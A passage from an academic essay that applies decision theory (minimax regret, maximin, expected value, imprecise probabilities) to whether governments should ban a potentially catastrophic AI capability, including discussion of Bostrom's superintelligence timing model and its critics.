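Ban therefore beats both Licence and Allow in two-way comparisons, but it loses when all three are available. Decision theorists call this menu dependence. It violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding or removing an option nobody chooses should not change the choice among the others. The statistician Herman Chernoff and the mathematician John Milnor both drew attention to the problem in 1954 papers. Minimax regret can even produce a cycle. Anderson and Zachary give an example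 in which y beats x, z beats y and x beats z in pairwise comparisons.

They also prove that if an option is the single best one in at least one scenario, someone can always make it the minimax-regret choice by inventing a further option. Ban is the single best option if the capability proves catastrophic, and Allow is the single best if it proves safe, so supporters of either could exploit this.

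Supporters of a ban might propose a national defence programme to accompany it. Say that it would yield a net benefit of 30 if the danger is real, because it also protects against related threats, and cost 20 if it is not. Supporters of unrestricted use might instead propose a heavily subsidised crash programme, with a payoff of 1,000 if the capability proves safe and −1,000 if it proves catastrophic. Neither proposal would be adopted under the rule, but each would change the largest regrets of the original options:

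| Options on the list | Ban | Licence | Allow | Added option | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Ban and Allow | 100 | – | 900 | – | Ban |
| Ban and Licence | 60 | 80 | – | – | Ban |
| Ban, Licence and Allow | 100 | 80 | 900 | – | Licence |
| The three, plus defence programme | 100 | 110 | 930 | 120 | Ban |
| The three, plus crash programme | 1,000 | 940 | 900 | 1,000 | Allow |

In a public debate, each side chooses which options to talk about. A campaigner who says that the only realistic choice is between a ban and a licence removes the benefits of unrestricted use from the comparison. A company that describes the large benefits of a crash programme increases the regret attached to caution. These moves could not change how the original three options compare under expected value or maximin.

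Anderson and Zachary write about infrastructure, where the same weakness has financial consequences. National Grid, the British electricity network company, has used minimax regret in its yearly review of which network projects to start. If firms submit the projects, one could submit a project it doesn't expect to win to try to influence the choice among its rivals' proposals.

Considering several bans together can also change the result. Suppose two capabilities will either both prove safe or both prove dangerous. Banning either one forgoes a gain of 3 if they are safe and prevents a loss of 4 if they are dangerous. A government that considers them one at a time bans both, because 4 exceeds 3. If it considers them together, its largest regret is 8 if it bans neither, 6 if it bans both and 4 if it bans just one. It therefore bans one and allows the other, although the two are identical. The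 numbers come from an example by Anderson and Zachary about two construction projects. Vredenburgh's objection that precaution gives different answers for single decisions and for a series of them thus also applies to minimax regret. Which red lines governments adopt can depend on whether they vote on them separately or as a package.

### What defenders of the rule reply

Defenders of minimax regret accept that its ranking depends on the available options, and some think it should. A society that bans the capability gives up a gain of 100 if unrestricted use is possible, but only the 60 it could have had from a licence if it isn't. On this view, the table should list only what a government can do, which excludes the company's impossible crash programme. This doesn't help when people sincerely disagree about what is possible, such as whether a government could enforce the conditions of a licence.

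The economist Jörg Stoye gave a more formal defence by deriving minimax regret from a set of axioms. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2018) describes several of them. One is symmetry, which rules out treating any state as more likely than another. Another is a preference for hedging, which means that someone who is indifferent between two options finds a mixture of them at least as good. Stoye also replaces the independence of irrelevant alternatives with a weaker condition. Adding or removing an option must not change the ranking of the others if that option is never strictly optimal, meaning that in every state, some other option does at least as well.

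Minimax regret meets that weaker condition because regret compares each option only with the best payoff in each state. Adding a second, clumsier licence would not affect the comparison between the first licence and the ban. The condition also protects the rule from a kind of manipulation that works on people. Gulko and Leung report an experiment in which 36% of participants preferred a good pen to $6 in cash. When the experimenters added an ugly pen to the offer, 46% of another group chose the good one. A shopper who minimised regret would have ignored the ugly pen. To change the result in the running example, someone has to remove Ban or Allow, or add an option with a payoff above 100 in the safe state or above 0 in the catastrophic one. That limits manipulation, but the options in dispute in a debate about a ban are often the ones that would be best in some state.

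Manski defends minimax regret on practical grounds. Dominitz and Manski's 2026 paper contrasts its aim of helping people make better decisions with an approach that values consistency across hypothetical choices for its own sake. A government faces one list of options, so what it would have chosen from a different list may not matter much. This reply is fair where officials agree on the list, but weaker where the list itself is in dispute.

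Another result of Anderson and Zachary suggests that we can keep regret and remove menu dependence only if we accept probabilities. With at least three options, any rule that ranks them by combining their regrets continuously and satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives is equivalent to expected value with some set of probabilities.

They also consider measuring each option against the median payoff in a state instead of the best one, which makes the rule less sensitive to extreme options. In the running example, the government would then choose the licence from the original three options. Adding the crash programme would no longer shift the decision towards Allow, but adding the defence programme would still shift it towards Ban.

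### Minimax regret in climate policy

Climate economists have applied the rule in detail to a real policy problem. In *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021) started from the fact that there are many credible climate models and no agreed way to decide which is right. Analysts usually average the models' forecasts, but the three economists objected that equal weights have no good justification and that a model's success with past data does not show how well it will predict the future.

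They used six prominent climate models as the possible states. For each model, they worked out a policy: the path of emission cuts that would minimise the combined cost of the cuts and climate damage if that model were correct. A policy's regret was its extra cost if a different model turned out to be right. A planner preparing for the worst case would use the model that forecasts the most warming. A planner minimising regret also counts the cost of cutting emissions too much.

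The follow-up by DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, added uncertainty about the discount rate, the yearly rate at which analysts reduce the weight of future costs and benefits. A loss a century from now counts for about 37% of the same loss today at a rate of 1%, and about 0.1% at a rate of 7%. Part of the disagreement over the rate is about future economic growth, a question of fact, and part is about how much present people owe to later generations, an ethical question. The economists treated both as uncertainty. They combined the six models with seven rates, from 1% to 7%, to get 42 possible states, and compared 43 policies: the best path for each state, and a policy of making no cuts.

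Minimax regret pointed to a discount rate of 2%, near the bottom of the range. For most of the values used to weight costs and damages, the path it selected also kept warming below 2°C above the level of 1900–10. So the rule can support strong precautions even though it takes their costs into account. But the study doesn't show how an outright prohibition would fare, because the only options were doing nothing or cutting emissions at different speeds and by different amounts.

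The design also avoids much of the trouble with menus. The list includes the best feasible path for every state, so adding another feasible path could not raise the regret of those already on it. A path left off the list might still have a lower maximum regret than the winner. An analyst of AI policy could likewise start by identifying the best feasible policy in each state, instead of taking the options from the campaigners. The difficulty would be estimating the payoffs. Climate economists have equations, though disputed ones, that link emissions to temperatures and temperatures to economic losses, whereas the payoffs in the running example are invented.

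The list of states is harder to justify. In their 2026 paper, Dominitz and Manski write that nothing justifies believing that one of the six climate models is correct. They add that the two climate studies were too optimistic if warming could exceed what every existing model forecasts. They propose letting some states count more than others and including a catch-all state for the unforeseen.

### Dominitz and Manski on superintelligence

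In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski ask whether machines will become better than people at drawing conclusions from incomplete data, such as election polls that fewer than 2% of people answer. They see no sign that the current kind of machine learning will get there, because collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reveal anything about the people who never answer. They mention warnings of human extinction in passing, but take no position on whether governments should ban or license superintelligence. Nor do they rank the decision rules, since they consider expected value, maximin and minimax regret all reasonable to use and none more intelligent than the others.

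Their account of missing data bears on bans, though they don't make the connection. Nobody can observe how a patient would have fared under a treatment the patient did not receive. Similarly, a government that bans a capability everywhere cannot observe what would have happened if it had allowed it. Years of experience under a ban would not by themselves show whether the ban had been necessary.

Dominitz and Manski also ask decision makers to draw up a realistic list of states. It would be overconfident to leave out a state despite credible evidence for it, but a list of everything they can imagine would ignore what they know. Dominitz and Manski admit that this requirement is vague, and the minimax-regret choice depends heavily on which states are listed. Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner chooses a single quantity on a continuous scale, such as how strict a regulation should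 be, at most two of the listed scenarios determine the answer under fairly general conditions, however long the list is.

The running example is just as sensitive to an added state. Suppose the government adds a third state, in which the capability is catastrophic and the safeguards fail, as Häggström fears they might, and a licence brings a loss of 500. The largest regrets are then 100 for Ban, 500 for Licence and 900 for Allow, so the government bans the capability. Suppose it instead adds one of Sunstein's "miracles", a state in which the capability brings a gain of 5,000 with unrestricted use and 3,000 under a licence. The largest regrets are then 5,000 for Ban, 2,000 for Licence and 900 for Allow, so the government allows the capability without restriction. Each verdict would be the same whether the added state had a one-in-two or a one-in-a-million chance of being true.

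## The case for weighing expected harms after all

Maximin and minimax regret can lead a government to ban a capability because of a disaster whose chance is one in a million. Critics see this as a reason to return to weighing expected harms, even where the estimates are poor. They also argue that a government cannot keep probabilities out of its decision, because any choice it makes implies a probability for the disaster.

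### The probability implied by a ban

Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, but his lasting influence came from defending expected value. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he showed how to infer people's probabilities from the bets they prefer. An official might be offered a choice between two bets with the same prize, one that she wins if the capability proves catastrophic and one that she wins if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is red. If she is indifferent between the bets when 15 of the balls are red, her probability of catastrophe is 15%. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if they had a probability for every state and maximised expected value. (The values are utilities, which measure how much the person cares about each outcome.) The economist Milton Friedman agreed, writing in a passage that Sunstein quotes,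 "We may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event."

On the payoffs in the running example, a government that chooses Ban over both Licence and Allow acts as if the probability of catastrophe, p, were above 42.9%. If no licence is available, choosing the ban only requires treating p as above 10%. An official who puts p at 5% can still prefer the ban to the licence, but she then has to dispute the payoffs and argue that the licence would bring a loss of at least 1,140 in a catastrophe, not 80.

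Stating the implied probability can expose inconsistent policies. Suppose the government exempts its armed forces from the ban, but refuses to spend 10 on defences that would prevent a loss of 200 if the military's own system proved catastrophic. The refusal makes sense only if p is below 5%, and the ban only if p is above 42.9%, so at least one of the two decisions is a mistake.

Sunstein accepts that we can infer people's subjective probabilities from their choices, but doesn't think that this abolishes deep uncertainty. An observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, and nobody would conclude that the dogs know the odds. He also imagines drawing from an urn of 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions, where you win $1,000 for a blue ball and lose $1,000 for a green one. We can't learn what is in the urn from your willingness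 to draw. Elster, who made the point with his question about Norway in the year 3000, accepted that one can always elicit a probability, but argued that "we should not conclude that one ought rationally to act upon" it.

No single probability of catastrophe can explain the choices of a strict follower of maximin. She refuses a bet that wins a million if the capability proves safe and loses 1 if it proves catastrophic, as if the probability of catastrophe were above 99.9999%. She also refuses a bet that wins a million if it proves catastrophic and loses 1 if it proves safe, as if that probability were below 0.0001%. Her choices violate Savage's consistency conditions. His followers regard this as irrational, while a defender of maximin regards it as the natural result of having no probability to act on.

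Elster's reply shows that an elicited number may be worthless as a forecast. But the government still has to choose, and comparing expected values often requires less than a forecast. Officials can prefer a licence to a ban if they judge that p is below 42.9%, without having to defend a specific figure such as 15%. Anyone who insists on the ban because p is unknown should be able to explain why that judgement is unsafe.

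### Is maximin too pessimistic?

A government could avoid the inconsistency over its armed forces by following maximin everywhere. It would then pay for the defences as well, and for any other precaution that improved its worst case. The economist John Harsanyi thought that nobody could live this way. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), a reply to Rawls, he imagined someone in New York choosing between a tedious, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The plane might crash, so the worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death, and someone following maximin would take the tedious job. Harsanyi added that someone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

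Maximin's advice hardly improves if its defenders point out that people also die in New York. If death is the worst outcome of both choices, maximin gives no reason to prefer either job. A stronger defence is that Rawls recommended maximin only where reliable probabilities are missing, and we know roughly how often planes crash. The example therefore counts against maximin as a general rule but not against his restricted use of it.

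The economists Kenneth Arrow and Richard Musgrave objected to the restricted use too, arguing that people in Rawls's original position would choose maximin only if they were infinitely averse to risk. Economists often describe risk aversion with the utility function

u(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

where x is the payoff and a higher γ means a stronger dislike of risk. (At γ = 1 the logarithm of x takes its place.) Take a gamble that pays either 100 or 50. The table shows the guaranteed payment that a person would consider just as good as the gamble.

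| Risk aversion (γ) | 50% chance of the lower payoff | 1% chance of the lower payoff |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 75 | 99.5 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 54.0 | 81.8 |
| 100 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

As γ grows without limit, both columns approach 50, the worst outcome, and the probabilities stop mattering. This limit is maximin. Musgrave thought it unlikely that anyone is that risk-averse, and wrote that "if risk aversion is less than infinite, the outcome will not be maximin". Sunstein illustrates such extreme risk aversion with a choice between two options. One almost certainly brings great wealth but has a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome. Maximin selects the other, which has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible.

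Sunstein nevertheless rejects the charge that following maximin means being infinitely risk-averse. Risk aversion describes how someone responds to known probabilities, as in the table, and under deep uncertainty there are none. The charge assumes that someone who follows maximin has probabilities and ignores them, but whether she has any is the point in dispute.

Sunstein concedes that the charge has force where analysts know that a probability lies within a low range. If a truly terrible outcome had a chance of between 0.02% and 0.05%, for example, maximin could require regulators to eliminate the danger at any cost, even though they know it is remote. In the running example, Allow would have an expected value of more than 99 throughout that range, compared with 0 for the ban. Sunstein also thinks that pure deep uncertainty is rare in regulation, and that analysts can usually put at least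 rough bounds on a probability. If he is right, his concession applies to many of the cases where people invoke maximin. Whether it applies to AI depends on whether the credible estimates are low, and Häggström, for one, denies that they are.

### Bans without maximin

Someone can be very averse to catastrophe without being infinitely averse to it. Sunstein mentions such bounded aversion as plausible support for modest precautions. In an expected-value calculation, bounded aversion means multiplying the losses by a finite factor before comparing them with the gains. A government would do the same arithmetic if it learned that the catastrophe would be larger than it had thought.

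The break-even probability between Ban and Allow, G/(G + L), falls as the loss L grows relative to the gain G. The next table multiplies the losses from Allow (900) and Licence (80) by the same factor.

| Losses multiplied by | Ban beats Allow when p is above | Ban beats Licence when p is above |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 42.9% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 0.11% | 0.74% |
| 1,000 | 0.011% | 0.075% |

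With the losses multiplied by 100, a government that is confident p is at least 1% should ban the capability, and it needs neither maximin nor a precise estimate. This is probably the best argument for a ban that someone who insists on weighing harms can accept. Critics would have to dispute either the size of the losses or the claim that p is at least 1%. The last column assumes that safeguards let through the same share of a larger catastrophe. If they instead keep the loss at 80 however large the uncontrolled catastrophe would be, the ban still beats the licence only if p is above 42.9%.

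However, the method can justify a ban at any probability above zero if L is made large enough. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it lets a tiny chance of an enormous outcome outweigh everything else, and the standard illustration is Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. However unlikely you think he is to keep his word, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. In the same way, a campaigner could defend a ban on almost anything by describing a terrible enough catastrophe.

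Such numbers do appear in work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 calculation that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. That implies a future worth at least 10¹⁶ lives. Even if safe AI were worth as much as the lives of all eight billion people now alive, the break-even probability of extinction would be below one in a million. Häggström wrote in 2016 that he was extremely uneasy at the prospect of politicians taking this calculation literally.

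Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* describes a donor who can use $4,500 either to save a child from malaria or to raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). If survival would lead to 10¹⁷ future lives, the second option creates ten lives in expectation, while the first saves one.

A case for a ban can still rest on a substantial probability of extinction. At 10% or 20%, extinction is far more likely than the mugger keeping his promise, and the loss doesn't have to be astronomical for a ban to be better than unrestricted use. The objection applies to people who answer every low estimate by raising the stakes. It would apply equally to developers who claimed that AI might protect those 10¹⁶ lives from other dangers and that even a small delay is therefore intolerable.

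A government can keep the stakes from growing indefinitely by ignoring very small probabilities or by capping the size of the loss. Both approaches need a cut-off that is hard to justify. With a cap, for instance, deaths beyond some number make no difference. The government could instead adopt a person-affecting view, which counts effects on people who already exist but not the value of creating new ones. Preventing extinction is then no longer worth 10¹⁶ lives. Thornley argues that this advantage largely disappears because such views lead to their own dilemma over fission, in which one person splits into two.

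### Bostrom's timing model

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) shows that a person-affecting calculation can make a ban much harder to justify. The working paper's calculations often support an early launch. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, or some 62 million a year. Bostrom therefore argues that building superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

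His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

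so p has to be below about 97%. The result follows from the break-even formula with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. The loss is small because people have only a few decades to lose and nobody else counts.

The 97% figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. Bostrom's later versions discount future years, with 3% a year as the middle case. On his formulas, that discount alone lowers the threshold for launching now instead of never from 97% to about 44% if life becomes longer but no better. If life also becomes twice as good, the threshold is about 72%.

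He then lets the government wait while safety research reduces the risk. Write p₀ for the risk of a launch today and r for the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Waiting costs lives because about 2.5% of the people now alive die each year, so it pays only while research reduces the risk fast enough to make up for those deaths. Some of Bostrom's results, without discounting, are:

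| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

With a 3% discount rate and no improvement in the quality of life, the best delay is 29 years instead of none if the risk is 50% today and falls by 1% a year. If the risk never falls, the best choice in the model under the same assumptions is never to launch.

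In more elaborate versions, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study. In these versions, the best course is often to move quickly until that point, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

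### What the model leaves out

Reactions ranged from praise by the AI accelerationist known as Beff Jezos to moral condemnation by the philosopher Émile Torres, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026). Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose welfare was central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom acknowledges the omission and leaves an analysis that includes them for later. Häggström calls this a kind of deniability clause, because it lets Bostrom tell critics that the recommendations follow from the person-affecting view and are not his own. In the discussion below the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answers that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, and so worth working out separately.

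Adding future people to his simplest model greatly lowers the extinction risk at which launching superintelligence is still better than never launching it. Let F be the value of all later lives, measured in years per person now alive, and assume that superintelligence affects it only by causing extinction. Launching is then better if (1 − p)(1,400 + F) is greater than 40 + F, so the break-even probability is 1,360/(1,400 + F). With a constant population, every further year of human history adds one to F. A future of 12,000 years reduces the threshold from 97% to about 10%, and a future of 135,000 years reduces it to about 1%. Both futures are shorter than the some 300,000 years our species has already existed, so these results don't depend on the astronomical numbers that lead to fanaticism.

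The assumption that superintelligence affects later generations only by causing extinction favours the ban, because a successful launch might also protect them from other disasters. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching against dangers that accumulate while humanity waits. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. He found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

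People who give future generations only partial weight can still want a longer delay. One reader of the forum version reran Bostrom's timing model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. Every launch in Bostrom's basic results came at least four years later, and many came 10 to 20 years later. With an initial extinction risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. By then the risk would be about 6%, and people now alive could still expect to live about 1,000 more years.

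Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. He suspects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence, and objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Bostrom considers people's concern for their families but concludes that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake.

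Another forum reader observed that, under the simplest model, a 97% chance of extinction is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the killing monstrous, and taking the extinction risk is arguably worse because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that it leaves out how benefits and deaths are distributed.

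Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence, in which case waiting would do less harm. Bostrom agrees that this could change his answer considerably. He writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence only after 50 years of safety research. He calculates how the best delay would change if death rates fell but, as one reader complained, never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is.

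## What imprecise probabilities say about a categorical ban

Bostrom's timing model requires a single probability of catastrophe, while maximin and minimax regret require none. Under what Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty, analysts have a range of probabilities. Theories of imprecise probability let them compare the options under every probability that the evidence doesn't rule out.

The philosopher Isaac Levi defended this approach in a 1980 book, and the statistician Peter Walley did so in a 1991 book. Levi used the term "credal set" for the set of probability distributions that a person has not ruled out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee. Each member assigns a precise probability to every state, each member's opinion fits the evidence, and the committee as a whole represents one person's beliefs.

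The running example has only two states, so the credal set is a range of values for p, the probability of catastrophe. With more states, theorists usually require the set to be closed and convex, meaning that it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. As Dominitz and Manski note, a credal set covers only the states on the list.

### Reasons to refuse a single number

Levi thought that someone thinking clearly about the evidence could conclude that any exact probability would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). Someone who must give a single probability of heads will probably say one half both for a coin known to be fair and for an untossed coin of unknown bias, which hides the difference in evidence. With credal sets, the probability is exactly one half for the fair coin and anything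 from 0 to 1 for the other.

A defender of single probabilities can answer that the difference shows up after another toss, which would hardly change anyone's estimate for the fair coin but should change it a good deal for the untested one. That is true, but it doesn't explain why someone would rather bet on the fair coin now.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet against red than against blue. No single probability distribution can explain both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second that it is less likely. With a credal set, red has a probability of one third and blue anything from zero to two thirds, and people may dislike not knowing their chance of winning. The economists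 Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein think people may instead suspect that whoever offers the bet has manipulated the odds, which would be compatible with precise probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these choices were less common in some experiments than researchers had assumed.

A range can also follow from precise estimates. Suppose analysts put the chance that someone builds a dangerous system at 80% and the chance that safeguards fail at 30%, but don't know how the two are related. The probability that both happen is then at least 80% + 30% − 100% = 10% and at most 30%. It would be 24% if the two events were independent. The government doesn't need to assume independence with the payoffs in the running example, because Licence has the highest expected value at every probability from 10% to 30%.

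Averaging experts' opinions can introduce an assumption that none of them holds. Suppose two experts agree that two safeguards fail independently of each other. One puts the chance of each failure at one third, and the other puts it at two thirds. Their average for both safeguards failing is (1/9 + 4/9)/2, or about 28%. But their average for each failure is one half, which would make the chance of both 25% if the failures were independent. The averaged opinion treats the failures as linked, although both experts deny it. A credal set that keeps the two opinions separate preserves their agreement that the failures are independent.

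### Decision rules for a credal set

Choosing is difficult when the best option depends on which probability function in the set is used. Theorists have proposed several rules for that case, which differ in how much they leave to the decision maker.

Under Gamma-maximin, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, the government finds each option's lowest expected value over the credal set P and picks the option for which it is highest:

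maxₐ min over p in P of Eₚ(a)

Here Eₚ(a) is the expected value of option a when the probability of catastrophe is p. The rule explains the choices in Ellsberg's urn. For a prize of 1, a bet on red is worth one third, while a bet on blue might be worth nothing. A bet against red is worth two thirds, while a bet against blue might be worth only one third.

Levi proposed a more permissive rule. An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the credal set, and a rational person may choose only E-admissible options. He added conditions that depend on the person's values and can narrow the choice.

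An option is maximal if no single rival has a higher expected value under every distribution. Maximality is even more permissive than E-admissibility, because every E-admissible option is maximal and some other options are too. One of these is the poor licence with burdensome safeguards (a gain of 5 or a loss of 80). It beats Ban when p is below 5.9% and beats Allow when p is above 10.4%, so if p could be anything from 0 to 1, neither rival beats it throughout and it is maximal. It isn't E-admissible, because it never has the highest expected value.

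Minimax regret also has a version for credal sets. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty*, measure the regret of keeping an option by the most one could gain, in expectation, by exchanging it for a rival:

R(a) = max over rivals b and over p in P of [Eₚ(b) − Eₚ(a)]

The government then picks the option with the smallest R(a). Nakharutai and colleagues prove that this option is always maximal. The Gamma-maximin choice is also maximal, since a rival that did better under every distribution would have a higher minimum. So if one option does better than another under every distribution in the credal set, all these rules exclude the worse one.

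### The running example with three ranges

The expected value is 0 for Ban, 60 − 140p for Licence and 100 − 1,000p for Allow. The table applies the rules to three ranges for p, then repeats the narrowest range without the Licence option.

| Range for p | Lowest expected value: Ban / Licence / Allow | Largest regret: Ban / Licence / Allow | E-admissible | Gamma-maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
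| 0 to 100% | 0 / −80 / −900 | 100 / 80 / 900 | All three | Ban | Licence |
| 1% to 50% | 0 / −10 / −400 | 90 / 31.4 / 400 | All three | Ban | Licence |
| 1% to 15% | 0 / 39 / −50 | 90 / 31.4 / 89 | Licence, Allow | Licence | Licence |
| 1% to 15%, no licence | 0 / – / −50 | 90 / – / 50 | Ban, Allow | Ban | Allow |

When p can be anything from 0 to 100%, the credal set is vacuous, meaning it excludes no value of p. An option's lowest expected value is then its worst payoff, so Gamma-maximin becomes maximin and leads to a ban. The regrets are also the same as those calculated without probabilities.

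A range from 1% to 50% excludes about half of the possible values, but each option is still best somewhere in it. Gamma-maximin still leads to the ban, because the licence has an expected loss of 10 if p is 50%. Minimax regret leads to the licence, because its expected regret is at most 31.4 (the advantage of Allow over the licence if p is 1%), whereas the ban's could be 90. A critic could object that Gamma-maximin is too cautious, because the government gives up a possible expected gain of 58.6 from the licence, if p is 1%, to avoid a possible expected loss of 10.

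If evidence lowers the upper end of the range for p to 15%, the licence is worth at least 39 and beats the ban at every value in the range, so none of the rules allows the ban. Officials can then reject the ban with confidence without knowing whether p is 1% or 15%.

Gamma-maximin is simple to apply here because no option in the table does better in a catastrophe than in the safe state. Each option therefore has its lowest expected value at the upper end of the range for p, so the government acts as if p had its highest credible value. A campaigner who wants a ban has to persuade officials that p could be above 42.9%, or above 10% if no licence is available. The lower end of the range doesn't affect the decision.

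The lower end matters more under minimax regret. If it is 1%, the ban's largest regret is 90. The licence's largest regret is at most 80, however high the upper end is, so the government prefers the licence to the ban. But if the range runs from 3% to 100%, the largest regrets are 70 for Ban, 80 for Licence and 900 for Allow, so the government bans the capability. Evidence that rules out very low probabilities reduces what the government might lose by giving up unrestricted use.

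### The midpoint rule

Without the licence, Gamma-maximin and minimax regret lead to opposite decisions for the probability range from 1% to 15%. Under Gamma-maximin, the government bans the capability because the top of the range, 15%, is above the break-even probability of 10%. Under minimax regret, it allows the capability because the midpoint, 8%, is below 10%.

The midpoint matters for any choice between a ban and unrestricted use. Suppose p lies between l and u. With a possible gain of G and a possible loss of L, unrestricted use has an expected value of G − (G + L)p. The government regrets a ban most if p is at its lowest, and regrets unrestricted use most if p is at its highest:

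- Largest regret from the ban: G − (G + L)l
- Largest regret from unrestricted use: (G + L)u − G

The ban has the smaller regret if G − (G + L)l is less than (G + L)u − G. Rearranging gives

(l + u)/2 > G/(G + L)

The left side is the midpoint of the range and the right side is the break-even probability. A government that minimises regret therefore makes the same choice as one that maximises expected value with p at the midpoint. If the range is from 0 to 1, the midpoint is one half, which is why minimax regret without probabilities leads to a ban exactly when the loss exceeds the gain.

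Like the agreement at one half, the rule can fail once the licence is available as a third option.

Both ends of the range count equally, so raising the upper end strengthens the case for a ban even if hardly anyone believes the new figure. If one credible expert persuades the government to widen the range from 1–15% to 1–25%, the midpoint rises from 8% to 13% and the verdict changes from allowing the capability to banning it.

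### Bans that have to survive new evidence

If p could be anything from 45% to 90%, every rule would require a ban, and so would expected value with any probability in that range. Ranges such as 1% to 50% are harder, because under E-admissibility or maximality a government may ban the capability, license it or allow it freely. A campaigner who appeals to these rules can defend a ban as reasonable but can't claim that a government is mistaken to prefer a licence.

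Small improvements to the licence don't settle the choice either. Suppose engineers make the safeguards cheaper and better, raising the licence's payoff by 1 in both states. Officials who had been indifferent between the ban and the licence would now prefer the licence. But the ban still has the higher expected payoff when p is above 43.6%, so it remains E-admissible if p can be anywhere from 1% to 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this insensitivity to small improvements to distinguish options that people cannot compare from options that they consider equally good.

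If more than one option is E-admissible, a government could choose the one with the least bad worst payoff. It would then ban the capability if p lay between 1% and 50%, but license it if p lay between 1% and 15%, because a ban would not be E-admissible over the narrower range. Maximin would be used only to choose between options that the evidence cannot rank.

A categorical ban is meant to last whatever the balance of harms and benefits turns out to be. But a range that justifies a ban today may shrink. Each committee member revises p by Bayes' rule. If a test gives some result with probability c when the capability is catastrophic and s when it is safe, the new probability of catastrophe is

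p′ = cp / [cp + s(1 − p)]

Suppose a favourable result is ten times as likely when the capability is safe, and that repeated tests are independent. The outcome depends heavily on where the government starts:

| Favourable results | Range if p starts at 0 to 100% | Range if p starts at 1% to 99% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 to 100% | 1% to 99% |
| 1 | 0 to 100% | 0.1% to 90.8% |
| 2 | 0 to 100% | 0.01% to 49.7% |
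| 3 | 0 to 100% | 0.001% to 9.0% |

A government that starts with a vacuous range of probabilities never learns from testing, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Its range includes probabilities of catastrophe at or arbitrarily close to 100%, and some of them remain close to 100% after any finite number of tests. A government that starts with a range of 1% to 99% and follows Gamma-maximin bans the capability at first and switches to a licence after the third favourable result.

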